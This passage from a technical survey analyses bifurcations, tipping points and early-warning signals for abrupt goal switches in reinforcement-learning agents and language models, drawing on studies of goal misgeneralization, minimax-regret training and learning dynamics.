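| Explanation | Attractors as μ changes | Recovery rate | Slow sweep up and back |
|---|---|---|---|
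| Only the score changes | Same | Roughly constant | Same behaviour throughout |
| Basin crossing | Same, but a given start may lead to a different one | Stays above zero | Usually no switch, because the state stays in its basin |
| Random choice with changing odds | Same two destinations in changing proportions | Stays above zero | Same proportions in both directions |
| Saddle-node bifurcation | One vanishes at a critical value | Falls to zero | Different switching points if the other saddle-node is also in range |
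| Jump in a policy with discrete actions | One may vanish | May not fall | Switching points may differ |

The steps have to be small, or an experimenter can miss the recovery rate falling to zero before the agent switches goals. In the cusp model with r = 1, the recovery rate is 3x² − 1. An experimenter who lowered h from 0 to −0.2 and then to −0.4 would measure 2.0, 1.3 and 3.0. The last value belongs to the other goal, because the agent has already switched. At h = −0.38, just before the switch, the recovery rate is 0.19.

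The experimenter must also check that the environment doesn't have two attractors of its own. *Deep reinforcement learning for optical systems* (2020) reports hysteresis in a laser under a trained controller, but the laser itself has two stable states. One possible check is to record the policy's actions and replay them from a different start. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) uses this check on a policy that reduces drag on a blunt object. The system settled on a single attractor when the policy responded to the flow. Performance got much worse when the same actions were replayed without feedback, so the improvement depended on the closed loop.

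Numerical continuation can find both attractors and the unstable states between them, which simulation from many starts misses. It starts from a known fixed point or cycle, changes μ slightly, estimates where the fixed point or cycle has moved, and corrects the estimate with Newton's method. Because it solves for the fixed point or cycle directly, it can follow an unstable one, and it can follow a branch around the turn at a fold. Cyranka and colleagues already had most of the tools for this, since they used Newton's method to locate cycles of learned controllers and sometimes solved for the time step along with the cycle. However, they applied it at separate settings and didn't trace a branch from one to the next.

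Other versions of continuation need no equations and instead gently steer the real system onto the state they are tracking. *Theoretical analysis of a derivative free control based continuation algorithm* (2025) includes a numerical example showing that the method can fail close to a fold, where it matters most, because it could not settle on cycles there. No published study seems to have applied continuation, or a fine sweep in both directions, to a learned policy that switches between two goals.

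## Abrupt changes of behaviour in language models

In language models, by contrast, several researchers have looked for tipping points, where a model that has answered well so far starts to produce something wrong or harmful. The content of a model's text can change without its goal changing, so most of this work is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization.

### The closed loop of a language model

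A language model reads a text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The chosen token is added to the end of the context, and the process repeats with the longer context.

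A language model generating text with frozen weights and greedy decoding is a closed loop. The state is the whole context, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the context. In a chat, the environment also includes the user, whose messages depend on what the model wrote. For an agent that runs commands, the environment includes the files that the agent edits and later reads.

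Anything that stays fixed during a run can serve as a parameter, such as the temperature or the strength of steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations). A prompt is harder to classify because it is the starting state but also stays in the context and keeps influencing the output, perhaps less and less as text accumulates.

The analogy is loosest for attractors. The context grows with every token, so the loop never returns to an earlier state. Only a summary of the context can settle, such as the wording of the last few sentences or whether they are harmful. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models replied to each other without instructions, and many of their conversations became repetitive.

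With random sampling, a behaviour can persist without having an attractor of its own. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) models a conversation as a two-state chain, with a given behaviour either present or absent in each turn, and finds that the behaviour tends to persist once it has appeared. If, for example, the behaviour stays absent from one turn to the next 90% of the time and stays present 80% of the time, the influence of the first turn is multiplied by 0.7 each turn and falls to about 3% of its initial size after ten turns. In the long run, the behaviour appears in a third of the turns, however the conversation started.

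### The tipping index

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for when a response turns from good to bad. The derivation starts from a single attention head, which combines information from different tokens. Each token is represented by a vector, and the dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. The head averages the vectors in the context, giving more weight to those whose dot product with the latest token's vector is larger. The next output is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

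Let P be the vector of the prompt, G that of a good output and B that of a bad one. After n good outputs, the average is

c = aP + (1 − a)G, where a = 1 / (1 + n e^(G·G − G·P))

The next output is bad if x = c·(B − G) is positive. As good outputs accumulate, a shrinks and the average moves from P towards G. Setting x to zero gives the tipping index, the number of good outputs before the first bad one:

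n* = [P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)] e^(G·(P − G))

The numerator is how strongly the prompt favours good output, and the denominator is how strongly each good output favours a bad one. A good output can favour a bad one if B is longer than G and points in nearly the same direction. For example, let G = (1, 0), B = (1.1, 0.5) and P = (1, −1). The prompt favours good output by 0.4, each good output favours bad output by 0.1, and the exponential is 1, so n* = 4.

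If the prompt already favours bad output, the response is bad from the start. If the prompt favours good output and G·G is larger than G·B, then P and G both favour good output, and so does any average of them, so the response never tips to bad output.

The formula also predicts that saying "please" makes hardly any difference, because the vectors of polite words should be nearly perpendicular to both G and B. Relevant earlier text does matter, however. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) show that GPT-2, a small model, gives good or bad answers about vaccines depending on what it was asked earlier about the shape of the Earth.

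### How well the formula does

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports the main test, which used seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each question, Johnson and Huo estimated G and B by averaging a model's internal vectors over six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six bad ones. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases.

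This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the cases tip immediately. Coin flips would do as well only about once in 9,000 attempts, but a guesser who favoured immediate tipping would do so more often. In the earlier test on six of these models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, and always predicting immediate tipping was right in 13. A guesser with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each case would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since they share three questions and several of the models come from the same developers.

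The prediction and the observation also overlap. The February 2026 paper defines the observed tipping point as the first generated token at which the model's internal vector is closer to B than to G. The formula predicts immediate tipping if the vector is closer to B than to G after one generated token, so a prediction of immediate tipping is guaranteed to match the observation.

Johnson and Huo ran a more independent check by classifying 704 generated sentences by meaning. The classifications agreed with the internal vectors in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". But they counted off-topic and degenerate text as "bad", and small models often produce such text. The two disagreements appear to be the only cases without a bad sentence, so predicting a bad sentence every time would also have been right in 16 cases.

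The results also depend on the choice of phrases. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases, the confidence intervals for many combinations of model and question included zero, so they couldn't establish the direction of the prompt's bias for any one of those combinations. But they report that larger sets of phrases gave stable results.

The formula leaves out most of a real model, including its many layers and the learned matrices that transform each vector. Johnson and Huo added one full layer with random weights, and in all 50 versions, tipping came after about five steps instead of four. However, that layer's attention matrices were the simple model's plus a little noise, so the test covers only small departures from that model.

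For large commercial chatbots, the evidence is indirect because their internal vectors aren't public. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of bad content earlier in a conversation predicted a bad reply better than the user's last message did, and the conversation's length did not predict one. They argue that only an account like theirs explains this ordering. But it could also arise if each conversation had its own constant rate of bad replies, because many turns give a better estimate of that rate than one turn does.

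### A fixed boundary and a moving state

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) describes tipping as a "first passage", in which a moving state reaches a fixed wall at x = 0, so the tipping index doesn't mark a bifurcation. In the example above, x drifts from −0.4 towards 0.1, more and more slowly, while the rule that moves it stays the same. The text changes abruptly only because the output is always whichever option scores higher.

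The same equation does contain something like a bifurcation, at G·B = G·G. Every run of good outputs eventually ends if G·B is above that value, but can continue indefinitely if it is below. Lowering the first coordinate of B in the example from 1.1 to 1.01 raises n* from 4 to 49, and lowering it to 1.001 raises n* to 499. At 1 or less, the response never tips. The delay grows as 1/ε, where ε is the distance from the critical value, whereas near a saddle-node it grows as 1/√ε.

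A new prompt can't push the system across this critical value, because in the simple model G and B depend only on training and the topic. Changing P can alter the delay. If good and bad outputs both sustain themselves, changing P can also move the response from one basin to the other. So by Johnson and Huo's formula, a distribution shift that affects only the prompt never causes a bifurcation. In a real model, such a shift might still cause one, because the context also changes the internal vectors of later outputs, an effect the formula leaves out.

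Johnson and Huo also reduce the motion of x to a noisy map:

x(n+1) = x(n) + λx(n)(1 − ρx(n)) + noise

Without noise, the fixed point at 1/ρ has multiplier 1 − λ, so it loses stability at λ = 2 and the state starts to alternate, as the shower did at μ = 4. The map was tested by raising the temperature in two large models, whose text moved between frozen, intermittent and irregular patterns. In one model, frozen text reappeared at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.4. But temperature enters the map through the noise, not through λ, so these changes don't show that λ crossed a critical value.

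### A cue that selects a policy

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) offers an explanation that needs no bifurcation. A language model may approximate a mixture of conditional policies, each of which behaves differently on different kinds of prompt:

π(y|x) = Σ w_i π_i(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and w_i is the weight of policy i. In the full paper, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if gradient ascent on the expected reward can change only the weights, not the policies themselves, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one on the training prompts goes to zero. How the winning policy behaves on other prompts does not affect this outcome. In deployment, a cue in the prompt then determines which of that policy's behaviours appears.

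This is how their model learned to answer questions labelled A and refuse the same questions labelled B. In another experiment, they used years as labels because years have an order. They taught a model to imitate three policies, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first, 78% of the model's responses followed the 2024 policy. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, 81% followed the 2025 policy, and after further training on 2026, 96% followed the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Each round of training moved the cutoff by a year, but behaviour still changed abruptly past the cutoff.

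A cue can also build up gradually. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's preference between two concepts as log odds, to which prompt examples and steering contribute additively. Suppose the log odds of the second concept start at −6 and each example adds 0.5. Its probability is then 12% after 8 examples, 50% after 12 and 88% after 16. The probability rises smoothly, but greedy decoding can make the output change abruptly at 12 examples. The paper's log-odds model predicted the number of examples at which behaviour switched, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values.

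Some switches in behaviour need very little context. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025), two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition changed the answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11 in every frontier model tested. The paper explains this as one score overtaking another. Two examples are too few to show much about whether the underlying probability changed gradually.

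Barzdukas and colleagues found that training roughly doubled the probability of the helpful character, but accuracy under greedy decoding rose by only a little over half. They suspect that greedy decoding had exaggerated small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary tests with sampling at temperature 1, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%.

The tipping and mixture accounts make opposite predictions about the effect of good text. In delayed tipping, each good output brings the model closer to a bad one. In the mixture account, the context selects a policy, so good sentences are evidence for the well-behaved policy and should make a bad sentence less likely. An experimenter could test this by inserting 0, 5 or 20 good sentences after the same prompt and measuring whether the probability that the next sentence is bad rises, as the tipping account predicts, or falls.

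A fall wouldn't rule out feedback. When Barzdukas and colleagues started a response with one character's name, the rest followed that character's policy, so what the model has already written can determine which policy it follows next. To look for a bifurcation, an experimenter could blend the internal vectors of two cues in small steps, first in one direction and then back, while keeping recent outputs in a context of fixed length. Hysteresis would reveal two attractors, provided the temperature was low enough for the model to stay in one of them.

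### Measurements of real bifurcations

Researchers sometimes use "bifurcation" in a different sense. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 responses to each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false responses, and these usually diverged at the first token. Akarlar calls this bifurcation, but it is closer to a basin crossing, because the prompt and settings were the same each time and the different outcomes came from random sampling.

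Akarlar also copied internal activations between responses to the same prompt. Copying from a false response into a correct one made the result false in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected the false response in at most 33.3%. He concludes that false responses have a stronger attractor than correct ones. But resampling these prompts gave a correct response only 10.4% of the time, so disturbing a correct response may return the model to its usual mistake.

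*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of real bifurcations. Jones feeds back the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of choosing a token. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the context doesn't grow. This makes the loop smooth and deterministic, with 896 variables in the smallest model. Changing the temperature or the steering moved this loop between repeating text and chaos in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

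In the smallest model, at one temperature, a stable loop that reads "is it is it" disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation when the steering vector reaches 6.28% of the length of a typical internal vector. Just above this critical value, the state lingers where the loop used to be. It took 14 rounds to leave that region when the steering strength was 0.0001 above the critical value, and 144 rounds when it was 0.000003 above. Jones calculated both numbers from the model's derivatives, without fitting anything to the observed times. At four other saddle-nodes, forecasts made in advance were within one round of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases.

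Jones also proved, with computer assistance, that two different repeating texts can both be attractors at the same settings, so each sudden change in the text had to be checked individually. Of eight places where the loop switched from one family of texts to another, two were basin crossings and two were places where a family ended. Jones couldn't resolve the other four.

The text can also look stable when the loop is chaotic. In 65 of 182 chaotic cases along one line of settings, the most probable token repeated in a perfect cycle for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities never settled.

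These results show that a trained language model can bifurcate when an experimenter closes the loop in this way. Ordinary generation differs because it feeds back single tokens and its context grows. Also, "is it is it" would not normally count as a goal. Jones used 4,000 multiplication problems to test whether chaos in the artificial loop was related to ordinary sampled answers. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that made the loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

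## Thresholds in the training data and the objective

All the thresholds so far belong to a trained system whose weights no longer change. Training has thresholds of its own. A small change in the training levels or the reward can produce a different policy, and so can stopping training a little earlier. If α stands for one such feature of training, the closed loop becomes

s(k+1) = T(s(k), π_α(s(k)); μ)

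Changing μ puts the same policy in a new environment, while changing α produces a different policy. A plot of deployment behaviour against α may well have a jump, but each point comes from a different policy, so the jump doesn't show that any one of them would change its behaviour abruptly as its environment shifted.

### How often the two goals must come apart

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the training levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares made them more likely still. The researchers tested no shares between 0 and 2%, so any threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

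Their maze agents needed far more variety. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Mini and colleagues studied a mouse trained with a 5-by-5 region, where 24 of the 25 squares are not the corner, and it still went to the corner in some mazes. The cheese was never far from the corner during training, so the mouse probably lost little reward by heading there. Whether the proxy survives training depends on how much reward the agent loses by pursuing it. That loss depends on both how often the two goals lead to different squares and how far apart those squares are.

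*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and sorts levels by how much return on the intended goal a policy can lose by pursuing the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Let α be the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing, and let the rest be non-distinguishing.

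Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal in every level. They construct such a policy by always choosing what is best for the proxy goal. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. If deployment consists entirely of distinguishing levels, the same policy can lose more than C on average. For example, with ε = 0.02 and the cheese away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training and may lose everything in deployment.

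The theorem shows only that training could end at such a policy. Whether training ends there depends on which policies the network and the training method make more likely. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or provides reward more often.

The theorem also doesn't imply a jump at α = ε. Suppose every failure loses the full return of 1. A policy within the tolerance can then fail in at most a fraction ε/α of the distinguishing levels. With ε = 0.01, that is all of them at α = 0.01, half at α = 0.02 and a tenth at α = 0.1. The worst case improves steadily as distinguishing levels become more common.

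Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs. They built three gridworlds, varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the trained policies on distinguishing levels only:

| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
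| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels and collected plenty of proxy reward in the distinguishing ones, as goal misgeneralization requires. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough.

These scores are averages over several training runs, so they can't show whether each policy improves gradually as α rises or whether a growing number of policies switch completely. A further test suggests gradual improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed, placed the cheese in 122 different positions, and ran one trained policy per setting. As α rose, the policy succeeded for a larger share of the positions. Policies from the middle of this range pursue the cheese in some positions and not in others, so they would suit an experiment that moves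 the cheese step by step with the policy frozen.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Designers may not know which proxy goal an agent will learn, and so may not know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding those levels through regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return V that the policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

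A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest regret under the worst possible mix Λ:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

A second algorithm, called the adversary, searches for that worst mix.

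Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy within ε of this minimum also scores within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were initially. They assume that the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum then has regret of at most ε under every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. If the policy observes only part of the level, the minimum may be above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

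The adversary has to maximise regret and not just look for levels where the policy scores badly. Some levels have no solution, so every policy scores badly on them and training on them teaches the agent nothing about its goal. An adversary that maximises regret avoids these levels because their regret is zero.

Real adversaries are less thorough than the theorem requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one samples levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret for training. The other also makes random edits to the levels it keeps. In the corner task, both methods produced policies that generalized correctly at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. With access to the exact regret, the editing method did so in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. These adversaries lower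 the threshold by training the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than the original mix would.

The researchers could calculate the exact regret because they could compute the best possible return in their small gridworlds. In most environments, an adversary has to estimate the best return, for example from the agent's highest return so far in the level. This estimate failed with keys and chests because an agent seldom opens all the chests by chance when there are only three chests. The estimated best return was therefore too low, which made the regret seem small, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

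An adversary that only replays levels can't help if α is zero, because it never encounters a distinguishing level. Editing levels in ways that could create distinguishing ones prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero. Both approaches also require the reward to be correct in unusual levels, which designers may have thought about least.

### Why the best policy can jump

Ordinary training needs a certain share of distinguishing levels because of the tolerance ε. A perfect learner would need hardly any. At α = 0, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same, so the best policy in distinguishing levels is undetermined. It becomes fully determined at any α above zero, however small, because going to the cheese then earns more.

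Ties also make the best policy jump when the reward changes. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, describe an agent that receives a reward of cx at position x. The agent should go right if c is slightly above zero and left if it is slightly below.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ. If no reward changes by more than r, no value changes by more than r/(1 − γ), so values depend continuously on the reward. The best action can still change abruptly, because when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best one. To stay optimal, a policy that had picked the other action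 has to switch, and a policy that had chosen evenly between the two has to go from taking the best one 50% of the time to taking it every time.

A gradual change of environment can have the same effect. In another example from Ingebrand and colleagues, an agent can freely enter a room with a reward of 1, but to reach a room with a reward of 10 it must run against a treadmill. The agent should go for the larger reward if it is faster than the treadmill, and for the smaller one otherwise.

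Adding numbers to this example separates the two kinds of threshold. Let the agent's speed be 1, the treadmill's length 2 and the treadmill's speed w, so that crossing takes 2/(1 − w) steps. Let γ be 0.99, and let the smaller reward be available at once. The larger reward is then worth 10 × 0.99^(2/(1 − w)), which falls to 1, the value of the smaller reward, at w = 0.991. The best policy switches from up to down at that speed. A frozen policy that always goes up still reaches the larger reward at w = 0.991, but arrives late. Its closed loop changes qualitatively only at w = 1, where the treadmill becomes too fast and the agent gets stuck at the near end.

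An abrupt change of behaviour can therefore be correct. A policy that observes the treadmill's speed ought to turn around at 0.991, and one whose behaviour changed smoothly with speed would make mistakes on both sides of that value. Ingebrand and colleagues expect such jumps to be sparse, and they expect the best policy to change continuously or not at all between them.

### Random choice smooths the jump

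Many training methods reward a policy for keeping its choices somewhat random. They add κ times the entropy of the policy to the reward, where entropy is a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices and κ is called the temperature. The best policy then picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/κ), where Q(a) is the action's value, which now includes the entropy bonus for later steps. If we treat the treadmill as a single choice between two rooms, the probability of going up is as follows:

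| Treadmill speed | Value of going up | Best choice without entropy | Chance of going up, κ = 0.1 | Chance of going up, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.66 | Up | 100% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 1.34 | Up | 97% | 58% |
| 0.992 | 0.81 | Down | 13% | 45% |
| 0.995 | 0.18 | Down | 0% | 31% |

The behaviour now changes gradually instead of abruptly, and more gradually at the higher temperature. The drawback is that at κ = 1 and a speed of 0.995, the agent still goes up in 31% of episodes, for a reward worth less than a fifth of the alternative.

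Xu proves that for any temperature κ above zero, the policy changes continuously with the reward. If no reward changes by more than r, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most r/(2κ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the reward can move a probability by up to 5 percentage points when κ = 1 and by up to 50 when κ = 0.1, so at low temperatures the bound allows changes that an observer would call abrupt.

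Smoothing doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. If training contains no levels that distinguish between the goals, the entropy bonus affects the agent's behaviour in such levels only through whatever the network generalizes from other levels.

### Policies with limited attention

The jumps at ties are changes in which policy is best. In Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, by contrast, a change in the objective produces a textbook bifurcation. They study agents without memory that pay a cost for information, meaning for every bit by which their actions depend on what they observe. The agent minimises

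F = I/β + C

where C is the ordinary cost (the negative of the reward), I is the information used, and β sets how cheap attention is.

Their simplest example has two states and two actions, one leading to each state. The agent earns a reward whenever the state changes. It can't see the state, but it can see a clock, and the objective penalizes information from the clock as much as any other information. If the agent ignores the clock, the best it can do is choose each action with equal probability, which earns the reward half the time. If it uses the clock to alternate between the actions, it always earns the reward.

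Let the agent take the first action with probability (1 + m)/2 on even steps and (1 − m)/2 on odd steps, so that m = 0 is coin-flipping and m = 1 is strict alternation. The state then changes with probability (1 + m²)/2. With a reward of 1, and information measured in natural units, minimising F gives

m = tanh(βm)

For β up to 1, the only solution is m = 0. Above 1, two more appear, at m = ±0.17 for β = 1.01, ±0.86 for β = 1.5 and ±0.96 for β = 2. They correspond to starting the alternation with one action or the other. This is the gradual form of the pitchfork bifurcation. Coin-flipping (m = 0) remains a solution above β = 1, but Fox and Tishby's optimization algorithm moves away from it after the slightest disturbance.

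In their second example, a robot carries items along a corridor, using a fairly reliable location sensor and a poor sensor for whether it is loaded. As β grows, the policy becomes periodic with period 2 when the clock becomes a better guide to the load than the load sensor, and the period later doubles to 4. In the limit, the robot unloads on schedule even when its sensors indicate that it is in the wrong place or carrying nothing. This policy would do badly if the environment changed so that the schedule no longer matched it. The bifurcation in training would then have created the conditions for a failure in deployment, even if the frozen policy itself never bifurcated.

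### Simple policies first

The length of training also affects which goal an agent learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) explains this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

The theory describes an idealized learner that doesn't pick one setting of the weights but spreads its belief over all of them, favouring those with low regret in the episodes seen so far. After n episodes, the belief concentrates around the type of policy with the lowest value of

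F = nG + λ ln n

G is the policy's average regret. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. It is low when a large volume of nearby weight settings does almost equally well, so that the policy doesn't need precise tuning. When n is small, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. Because n grows much faster than ln n, regret matters more and more, and a better but more complex policy eventually takes over. With Δλ and ΔG as the differences in complexity and regret, this happens at the n* that satisfies

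n*/ln n* = Δλ/ΔG

This formula connects the length of training with the training mix. The regret of a corner-seeking mouse is proportional to how often the cheese is somewhere else. Suppose that seeking the cheese is 200 units more complex than seeking the corner. If seeking the corner has an average regret of 0.1 per episode, the idealized learner switches to seeking the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the cheese leaves the corner a tenth as often, the regret is 0.01 and the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. Longer training should therefore make up for rarer distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found weak evidence for this. In the task with the dish, training for substantially longer made their agents only slightly more robust.

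Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was at a random position in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. With α = 0.6, training typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Between these stages, regret fell rapidly while estimated complexity rose. Across 25 networks, estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

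Stopping training in the second stage would have produced a case of goal misgeneralization, even though the cheese was at a random position in most episodes. With α = 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.99, the networks skipped the second stage and went directly from the first to the last.

These experiments agree with the theory but are a weak test of it, since many accounts of learning would also predict that better policies are more complex and come later. Elliott and colleagues also note that nobody has worked out how the idealized learner relates to gradient descent, the method that trains the networks. Their main theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state, which holds in deterministic environments but often fails in random ones.

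The switch at n* also differs from a bifurcation. In the theory, both types of policy are local minima of the regret before and after the switch, and only their ranking changes. In the cusp model, this corresponds to h passing through zero, where the two attractors are equally strong, rather than to a fold, where one vanishes.

### When learning itself has two attractors

Learning can also have attractors, in which case the outcome depends on where training starts. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses between two branches of a task, S and E. The agent has to track three features, but its internal representation has only two dimensions, so some features must overlap. Branch S never needs features 1 and 2 together, and branch E never needs features 2 and 3 together.

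An agent that mostly chooses S learns to store features 1 and 2 in the same direction, which doesn't reduce its reward on S but makes it perform badly on E. Because it performs badly on E, it becomes less likely to choose E, so it never collects the data that would correct the overlap. Suppose the reward for E is 0.5 higher than for S before accounting for errors. With a representation fitted to S, the agent gets a reward of 0 on S and −0.5 on E. With one fitted to E, it would get 0.5 on E.

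Let p be the probability of choosing E and b the extra payment for it. If the representation always fits the agent's current data perfectly, p changes according to

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(b − D(p))

where D(p) is how much larger the error is on E than on S. It equals 1 when p is below 0.38 and −1 when p is above 0.62, and it falls smoothly in between. For b between 0 and 1, both p = 0 and p = 1 are attractors, with an unstable point between them. At b = 0.5, this point is p = 0.44. An agent that starts by choosing E 43% of the time ends up never choosing it, and one that starts at 45% ends up always choosing it.

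The equation also implies hysteresis. If the designers raise b during training, an agent that prefers S but still occasionally tries E keeps preferring S until b exceeds 1. If they then lower b, the agent keeps preferring E until b falls below −1.

Shi and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point in neural networks. With a two-dimensional representation, only 4 of 100 agents that began with a low preference for E ended up choosing it most of the time, compared with all 100 that began with a high preference. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up favouring E, so the added capacity removed the dependence on the starting point.

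Continuing to replay enough old experience from E for the representation to keep fitting E can also remove it. A small entropy bonus makes the agent visit E more often but can leave the overlap in place. A large bonus leaves a single attractor, where the agent mixes the two branches and may not earn the most reward.

This trap is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent earns less than it could in training. But the training mix could produce a similar dependence on history. Suppose a mouse learns to seek the cheese at a high α and then continues training while α falls slowly to zero. At α = 0, seeking the cheese still earns full reward, so changing goals would not increase the mouse's reward. A mouse that trains at α = 0 from the beginning learns to go to the corner. The two could end up with different goals after identical final training, much as Brown and Young's agents kept preferences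 from an earlier stage. Singular learning theory suggests that the first mouse might eventually drift to the simpler goal, since seeking the corner would no longer reduce its reward. The experiments described here trained each agent with a fixed α, so they can't show whether it would.

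## Warning signs before a bifurcation, and when they fail

A frozen policy can approach a bifurcation in deployment without any sign of it in its score. In the cusp model of an agent choosing between two goals, the resting state drifts only a little before the fold. The agent's response to disturbances changes much more, because it returns to its course more and more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down. Since the early 2000s, ecologists and climate scientists have tried to use this effect to predict collapses, with mixed results.

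### Critical slowing down

Close to an attractor, a small distance δ shrinks at the recovery rate λ. Adding random disturbances of strength σ gives

dδ/dt = −λδ + σξ(t)

where ξ(t) is white noise, meaning that the disturbance at one moment is unrelated to the disturbance at any other. The disturbances increase the variance V of δ at rate σ². Recovery shrinks δ at rate λ, and therefore δ² at rate 2λ, so

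dV/dt = σ² − 2λV

and the variance settles at σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation over a time Δ, which is the correlation between δ now and δ a time Δ later, is exp(−λΔ). Whatever distance there is now shrinks by that factor, and the rest of the later distance is new noise. As λ falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

In the cusp model with r = 1, the recovery rate is 3x² − 1. For an agent heading for the proxy, the formulas give these values:

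| h | Recovery rate | Time for a push to shrink to a tenth | Variance | Autocorrelation over Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 0.25σ² | 0.37 |
| −0.30 | 0.86 | 2.7 | 0.58σ² | 0.65 |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 12 | 2.6σ² | 0.91 |

Losing the proxy attractor would be desirable, but the model is symmetric, so an agent heading for the intended goal would show the same values at h = 0, 0.30 and 0.38, just before it switched to the proxy.

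With 100 observations at each setting, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about 0.09 at h = 0 and 0.08 at h = −0.30, which is small enough to detect the change from 0.37 to 0.65, but not by a wide margin. The variance can mislead because it also depends on the noise. If σ rises by 53% while h stays at zero, the variance rises as much as it would if h fell to −0.30, but the autocorrelation stays at 0.37. Measuring both therefore helps distinguish a change in h from a change in noise.

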